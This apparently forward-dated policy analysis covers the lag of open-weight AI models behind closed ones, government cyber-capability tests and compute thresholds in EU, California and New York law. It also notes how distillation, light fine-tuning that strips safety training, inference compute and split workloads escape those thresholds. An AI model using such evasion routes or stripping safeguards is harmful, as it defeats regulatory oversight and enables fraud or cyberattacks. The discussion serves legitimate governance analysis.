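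The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it with a different index from Artificial Analysis, designed for comparisons over time. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. An average over time is therefore longer than the lag on the day of a major release. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a rule that bound only American developers would leave a considerably stronger model available for download.

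A trend on one index is a poor guide to the future. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on that date. The title was partly a joke. When Dborin repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout, and much of the apparent catching up came from coding. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for 3 December, the day the line should have reached zero, though it comes from a different index.

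Other measures from 2026 give four to eight months:

- Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives about seven months for a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.
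- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier in April, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.
- CAISI (2026) later judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

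In 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine benchmarks with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on eight with private questions. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model first passing it, measured at scores typically five percentage points apart. The most likely explanation for the difference is that developers of open-weight models do more to prepare for public tests, or do less to keep the questions out of their training data. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

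The figure for private benchmarks has its own weaknesses. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower a model's score. Several of these benchmarks are also only partly private. Even so, a lag measured only on public tests is probably an underestimate.

### Cyber skills

For a regulator, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the average lag, and most of the evidence on dangerous skills concerns cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports mid-2026 tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind closed models of similar skill. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

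The range comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the second, the model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind. But carrying out a whole attack is closer to what a criminal would need than solving short tasks, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

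A lag of a few months can also hide a large gap in ability when the frontier moves suddenly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' cyber skill in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the strongest closed models. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, while the closed models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The strongest closed models turned an average of 20 of them into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did this with none of them.

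AISI had cautioned that its earlier results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps. By September, one had at least partly done so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete, sophisticated exploits on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, but an independent measurement gives a similar lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. A separate Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks put open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers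 find*.

The AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI figures are all for leading open-weight models, which need several AI chips. DeepSeek V4 has slightly more than half as many parameters as Kimi K3, so its weights would fill at least nine H100s at 4 bits per parameter. If the extra lag for small models is as long in cyber skills as it seems to be in general ability, the best model that runs on a single gaming card would be about a year behind the closed frontier in cyber skills.

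### What a lag in months leaves out

All these measurements cover only models that people outside the developer could test. Leading companies sometimes withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of computer systems. Raschka counts only closed models that were publicly available, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag behind the best models in existence is therefore longer than these measurements show.

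Matching a score once is also easier than matching it reliably. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed, but most real networks have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacked.

Speed matters most on long tasks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. At 100 tokens per second, one gaming card would need about 28 hours to write ten million tokens, and about 12 days to write the 100 million that AISI allowed for each attempt on the simulated network. The real times would be shorter, because much of the budget is text that the model reads, which a card processes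 faster than text it writes. But a long attack also needs far more working memory than the 8,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumed. A customer of a model provider avoids both limits, so small hardware is a bigger handicap for an attack that runs for days than for answering questions.

The lag is also a relative measure, and some dangers depend on a model's absolute level of skill. In a test Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A larger lead for closed models would not have made Firefox users safer, except to the extent that defenders had used those models to find and fix the flaws first.

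### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

The price of running a model at a given level of ability has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how the cost of reaching the same benchmark score changed, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. It calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged. Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, the cost fell five- to ten-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 on today's best model would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two.

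Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, so a model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. Earlier researchers had used prices per token to estimate declines of 10- to 1,000-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline, partly because they counted the cost of running the whole benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell about 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, the data were too sparse to show whether the cost fell at all.

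Part of the fall in price comes from competition between providers, which doesn't help people who run models on their own machines. To exclude this, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host and which should therefore sell for close to the cost of running them. After they also divided out the falling price of hardware, about a three-fold improvement a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. This is close to the rate for training, which works out at about 2.5-fold a year. Owners of gaming cards benefit from better algorithms and, when they replace the card, from better hardware.

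Using the newest models has not become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning. Users save money by waiting for a cheaper model that can do the same tasks, as in AISI's recent cyber tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. On the tasks shared by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, which include each company's profit or subsidy, so the figures are only a rough guide to the computation used.

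## Which models do the legal compute thresholds catch, and which do they miss?

A model can match last year's best models and still fall below every legal compute threshold, because the thresholds are based on training compute rather than capability. Three laws contain such thresholds as of late 2026. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. Whether a distilled or modified model crosses a threshold depends largely on how the total is defined, including whose compute counts and for which steps.

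### The European Union's two tiers

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Most duties fall on the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. The Act sets no compute threshold for this basic tier, so the European Commission supplied one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a text prompt. The Commission chose this figure as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the 6ND rule, that would be about 17 trillion tokens.

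The 10²³ FLOP figure is only an indicator. The rules don't cover a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech, though they do cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. Companies in this tier must document how they built the model, give information to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

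The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The company can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and its extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

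Developers of open-weight models are partly exempt. They need not write the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if they publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and do not charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models in the systemic-risk tier.

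The Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that, under one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes), this includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. For a distilled model, the synthetic data is the teacher model's answers, so the compute used to generate them counts. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher, which is usually far larger.

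People who modify someone else's model take on duties of their own only if they change it significantly. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Modifiers often cannot know or estimate that figure. If the original is a systemic-risk model, they can then use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Modifiers above the threshold have to document only their own changes and new training data.

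The Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind the courts. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by restricting a model's access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

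### California and New York

The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report any model above that threshold to the Department of Commerce, along with the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model that had crossed the threshold.

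In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

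Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report on each model it releases, giving its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Heavier duties apply to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

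Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the version of New York's RAISE Act signed by the governor in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 dropped this clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the clause is absent from the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

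The amended RAISE Act copies California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test, but is stricter in some other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, large developers must register with the state every two years, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act exempts universities doing academic research.

Neither state's law exempts open-weight models. Both laws define "deploying" a model as making it available for use, modification or copying, which covers publishing the weights. A company that publishes the weights of a frontier model must therefore publish the required report, but neither law lets the state block the release.

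### Three models under these laws

The table applies the rules to a closed frontier model, a distilled model and a lightly fine-tuned open-weight model. The frontier model has the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The distilled model is the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made from Alibaba's Qwen. The fine-tuned model starts from the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

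| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | Systemic-risk tier | Above the threshold |
| Distilled student | 3.5 × 10²⁴, nearly all from Alibaba's pre-training | Basic tier | Below the threshold |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ from Meta, plus about 1.6 × 10²⁰ | Meta's original is in the systemic-risk tier; the fine-tuner has no provider duties | Below the threshold |

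The compute thresholds clearly catch frontier models, although a well-funded laboratory with little revenue would have only the lighter duties in California and New York.

The student model falls far below the upper thresholds. DeepSeek's fine-tuning took at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and by the 2N rule the teacher used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate the answers that DeepSeek kept. Under the one-third rule, DeepSeek would have taken on duties as a modifier of Alibaba's model only if its fine-tuning had used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough compute to train the student on six trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many as the teacher's answers contained.

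The student would stay below 10²⁵ FLOP even if its teacher's training counted, because Alibaba's pre-training, DeepSeek's pre-training of R1's base model and R1's post-training add up to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher, R1, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the threshold, so a rule that covered every student of a systemic-risk model would not cover this one. The original RAISE Act would not have covered it either, because its clause applied only to students of models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

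The $5 million floor would also have excluded most distillation. At $2 per chip-hour and 30 per cent of peak speed, $5 million buys about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a 32-billion-parameter student model on 14 trillion tokens. Training it on the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected from Claude would cost about $35,000. The clause that New York dropped could therefore have caught distillation only on the scale of a pre-training run.

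*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's summary, suggests, however, that smaller variants of a regulated model remain within the EU rules. If so, a leading developer would gain little legal advantage from distilling its own model into a smaller one, but an outsider who copied the same model through its API could still fall below the threshold.

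The one-third rule could also miss fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. For the fine-tuned Llama model, the table assumes LoRA and 100 million tokens of text, which takes about 1/80,000 of the compute that would trigger the rule. That could be enough, since researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for only $200. The legal test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing its refusals could plausibly meet it. But the Commission's FAQ says modifiers take on duties specifically when they pass the one-third mark. Pinsent Masons reported that the EU's AI Office, when drafting the guidelines, assumed no existing modification would bring anyone into the systemic-risk tier.

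The American laws are less clear about modifying an open-weight model that is already above 10²⁶. Their definition of a frontier model includes the compute of the original run, so a fine-tuned copy could be a frontier model too. But they define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and a fine-tuner has not. The more natural reading seems to be that the fine-tuner is not a frontier developer. Even if the laws did apply, a small fine-tuner would only have to publish the short report and report incidents.

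### What the laws leave uncounted

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that improve a model without a matching increase in the compute that the law counts. They wrote before SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so they compared the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the vetoed SB 1047. They proposed changes meant to make equally capable models count equally, however developers made them.

The executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, so that regulators could ignore the tens of thousands of small modifications that people share online. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fine-tuning would count only above 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore not count, even though it would bring the total above 10²⁶.

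Pistillo and Villalobos derived the 15 per cent figure from scaling laws. In the data they used, a model's prediction error varies by about 1 per cent by chance, so they took a 2 per cent improvement as the smallest reliable sign of new ability. If the error falls with compute to the power 0.15, this improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 per cent more. The result is very sensitive to the exponent, and with Kaplan and colleagues' value of about 0.05, the same improvement would take 50 per cent more compute. They acknowledge that some fine-tuning methods improve performance drastically with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original compute. A percentage threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether a small modification is dangerous, though it can identify a disguised second training run.

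California and New York have since chosen the simpler rule of counting all the fine-tuning a developer applies. This closes the gap for a company that trains a model in stages.

The next gap is model reuse, which includes distillation and two related methods in reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one that can eventually outperform it. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier trained models to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to about ten times, and they propose two repairs:

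- A student would fall under the rules whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher.
- For any model made by reuse, the threshold would be ten times lower: 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁵ in the United States.

The ten-fold estimate looks high for broad ability. It rests partly on distilled models that were about ten times smaller than their teachers, but a smaller model is not necessarily as capable. The source of the estimate plots one direct comparison, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Epoch AI's later guess of several times, but probably not ten, lies between those two figures.

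Of these changes, only the lower EU threshold would catch the DeepSeek student. It would be hard to apply consistently, because someone must decide which models count as reused. DeepSeek found many OpenAI-generated answers in ordinary web pages, so almost any recent language model has learned something from another. If a small amount of such learning counted as reuse, 10²⁴ would become the threshold for nearly everyone. If only deliberate distillation counted, regulators would need to know where the training data came from.

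The law already covers some unreleased teacher models. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the AI Act. The Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers once they start training a frontier model.

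In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and continues training. Because part of the larger model is already trained, this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train it from scratch. The EU would probably add the compute of both stages, and the new state laws appear to do so when the same developer carries out both. But these totals don't include the compute saved, so Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious.

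None of the laws counts the compute a model uses when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute. They propose adding the equivalent training compute to a model's total. Suppose a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and normally uses 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If its developer allowed 10¹⁴ FLOP per request, the law would, under their proposal, treat it like a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

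This proposal works better for models sold through an API than for open-weight models. The company selling access can cap how long its model reasons and could declare that cap to a regulator. With an open-weight model, each user decides how much inference compute to spend, so the developer cannot know the total before release. Pistillo and Villalobos also note that heavy inference makes every answer more expensive, which may limit how often anyone uses it to avoid a threshold. The expense is less of a deterrent to someone who needs only one difficult task done.

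### Is training compute a good enough proxy?

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, is the best-known case against thresholds. It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger older ones, and techniques such as distillation and longer inference improve performance while adding little to the developer's training FLOP. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter added that a fixed threshold rewards developers for staying below it, even if their models are no less dangerous.

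EU institutions have accepted part of this criticism. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. In 2025, Pinsent Masons quoted an official as saying that DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The official also said that benchmarks should supplement the threshold. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a threshold on a single quantity departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works.

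Defenders reply that a threshold is only a simple first filter for identifying models that should be tested. Training compute suits this purpose because it reflects both a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, and developers can estimate it before training begins. Most developers can see at once that they are far below 10²⁶ and need no lawyer or testing programme.

Treating thresholds as a filter is a good defence against the complaint that they catch harmless models. A company in the EU can show that its model is less capable than expected from its compute, so the mistake only leads to some paperwork. The defence is weaker against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because it depends on something else examining the models below the threshold. The EU can designate such a model, but California and New York cannot, and SB 53 only encourages developers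 to report incidents involving smaller models.

The defence also assumes that crossing the threshold leads to a test, which is true in the EU. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, but sets no standard for those assessments, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Crossing the threshold in California therefore mostly triggers disclosure.

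California's legislature acknowledged in its law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation, but it chose to spare those companies for now. That choice was easier to justify in 2025 than after September 2026, when GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits on its own.

### Other triggers

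SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. These tests are also useful for judging any alternative to training compute as a threshold. Training compute does well on advance notice and simplicity, but outsiders often have to guess it for closed models.

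A capability-based trigger would apply to any model that reached a given level of skill, including distilled and modified ones. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 came close to this by covering models that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final bill replaced that test with a fixed amount of compute and a cost of over $100 million.

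Choosing the right test is difficult. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o only in mathematics, so a trigger based on mathematics would have caught the wrong model. Tests of dangerous skills, such as AISI's simulated network attack, are more relevant, but they require expertise that a small developer may lack. Developers also learn the result only after training. If they publish the weights before testing the model, a regulator can no longer prevent copies from spreading.

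The EU can designate models based on their capabilities, but the Commission has given the details of this power little priority. In an internal note from early 2026, it listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's tasks but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Developer-based triggers depend on facts about the company, such as the $500 million revenue test, which works only in combination with the compute threshold. The original RAISE Act instead covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, which would have included a rich laboratory with no sales. A law could go further and regulate every model such a company makes, including small distilled models and teacher models it never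 releases. Companies would know in advance that the law applied to them, and auditors could check their accounts. But it would miss a start-up that distils someone else's model or an individual who fine-tunes one, which compute thresholds already miss.

A moving threshold would be easier to adopt, since the Commission can change the EU's number without a new law, but it is harder to decide whether to raise or lower it. The threshold was 10²⁵ FLOP when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a model 30 months later would need about a tenth of the compute to reach the same ability. A threshold for a fixed level of ability should then have fallen to about 10²⁴ FLOP over those 30 months. But the compute used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year in that period, so a threshold meant to select only the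 most advanced models should have risen about 56-fold, to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Political pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to cross 10²⁵ within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The wording of the laws also favours higher thresholds. The AI Act compares models with "the most advanced" ones, and SB 53 directs its reviewers to keep the definition at the frontier.

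A higher threshold would save regulators from examining dozens of models that are no longer exceptional, but it would not address dangers that arise once a model reaches a fixed level of skill. To cover those dangers too, a legislature would need a separate trigger for models behind the frontier, either a threshold that falls over time or a test for dangerous skills.

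## Could thresholds be lowered to reach small machines?

A legislature could keep lowering its threshold until the law covered models and machines that an individual can afford. Whether this would prevent harm depends on how much compute the harm requires. Several kinds of fraud and disinformation require less compute than much of the ordinary work in business and science.

### How little compute some harms take

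The most detailed estimates come from *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters from RAND, an American research institute. Puri first measured how quickly small models have improved, using the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Each score was an average over six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. For several score levels, Puri took the models that had beaten that level by a given date and recorded the size below which a quarter of them fell. For a score of 35 per cent, that size shrank about ten-fold in a year, roughly from 2024 to 2025.

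Small models have clearly improved, but the ten-fold figure is rough. If developers upload many small variants of one good model, the size a quarter of the way up the list falls, even if the smallest capable model is no smaller than before. The benchmarks are also old, and the best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52 per cent, so the trend is weak evidence about the most advanced skills. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to these tests.

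Puri then estimated the compute needed for four kinds of harmful campaign: phishing emails, disinformation from fake social-media accounts, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images. Puri based the scale of each campaign on real cases and measured what popular open models required to produce text, speech and images on a V100, an older Nvidia AI chip. A simulation then varied model size, the amount of content and, for most campaigns, the number of days. Puri widened the results tenfold in both directions to allow for tasks the simulation left out and for more efficient software.

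A single V100, or the M2 Ultra chip in Apple's desktop computers, could cover much of the resulting range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed even the highest estimates. The 2N rule gives similar results. Before the ten-fold widening, the largest phishing campaign in the simulation had 25,000 emails of 500 tokens each, or 12.5 million tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters would need 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write them, which takes one H100 about 40 minutes at 30 per cent of its peak speed. A chatbot that generated 1,500 tokens a day for each of about 280 people would produce as many in a month.

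It is less certain that such small models are good enough. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved it, but cites several experiments. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive on political topics as many larger ones. In others, people recognised fake faces and fake voices only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The evidence on phishing is weaker here because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. All these experiments show that single messages, images or recordings can convince people, but not that a whole campaign would succeed.

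The simulation also covers only the production of content. The phishing estimate, for example, assumes that the attacker already has access to the company's email accounts, which may be much harder to get than the phishing text. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, concludes that controls on chips can gain time, but that controlling what turns models into harms matters more in the long run.

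### The overlap with legitimate work

Puri asked whether a government could block these campaigns by lowering its compute limits, and estimated the compute for five legitimate jobs to find out. The table compares these jobs with the two campaigns that are mainly text. The figures for the campaigns apply the 2N rule to Puri's assumptions, without the ten-fold widening, and count only the tokens the model generates.

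| Job | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Disinformation campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Phishing campaign of 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 10¹⁵ to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for a company of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
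| Predicting the shapes of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

The figures do not support Puri's claim that every legitimate job needs more compute than any of the campaigns, because call transcription and email screening both need less than a large text campaign. Puri also based the email screening estimate on 800,000 tokens, but a thousand people receiving 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million. The corrected estimate is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is still at the bottom of the range for the disinformation campaign.

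A weaker form of the policy conclusion still holds. If a government gradually lowered a limit on the total compute a customer could use for one job, then by 10¹⁸ FLOP it would already stop the company from training its recommendation system, but it would not stop either text campaign. The limit would have to fall to 10¹⁵ FLOP to stop even the smallest phishing campaign, and that would also rule out the protein research and the automated driving. The attacker could evade the limit by splitting the work between several accounts or machines, which a law-abiding business could not do.

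Skilled cyberattacks take more compute, but the amount still overlaps with what ordinary uses need. If DeepSeek-R1 used all 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for an attempt on its simulated network, it would need about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, equivalent to seven hours of arithmetic on one H100. That is within the range for training the recommendation system. Such an attack differs in needing enough memory to hold a large model, so a limit on hardware might work better against it than a limit on total operations.

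Puri accepts that compute limits can still hold back harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of drones. But a disinformation campaign does not have to be large to matter. Puri based the disinformation case on a network of bots that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The network's effect on the vote is hard to establish, but a workload that small would not have attracted attention in a data centre.

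These figures are all for running models, which a training threshold does not limit. The language models Puri measured, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, are already public. A lower training threshold could at most delay better ones.

### A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP

The strictest detailed proposal aims at something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in preventing this, possibly for decades. It sets four rules for training:

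- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance from both American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only approved methods.
- Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train a model further if it existed before the treaty.

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but a test after training might come too late, because a sufficiently dangerous model might be impossible to contain. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so they set the limit slightly below the compute used for good open-weight models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which they did not consider dangerous in this sense.

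MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. MIRI also expected the treaty to take one or two years to come into force. By then, better algorithms would let developers achieve more with 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit needed a margin below what seemed safe at the time of writing.

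### The limit of 16 chips

Inspectors cannot check training on chips they do not know about, so the treaty also limits hardware. Any group of connected or co-located AI chips with more total speed or more total memory (1,280 GB) than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. For comparison, Ansari says President Biden's executive order required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, over 6,000 times the speed of 16 H100s.

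Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because of how long training would take. If the chips used 8-bit arithmetic and achieved half their peak speed, which is optimistic, they would reach 10²² FLOP, where runs need approval, in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP, where runs are banned, in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore do a run that needed approval but would struggle to do a banned one. At 30 per cent of the chips' 16-bit speed, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than six years. They also chose it because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would break the rule by accident.

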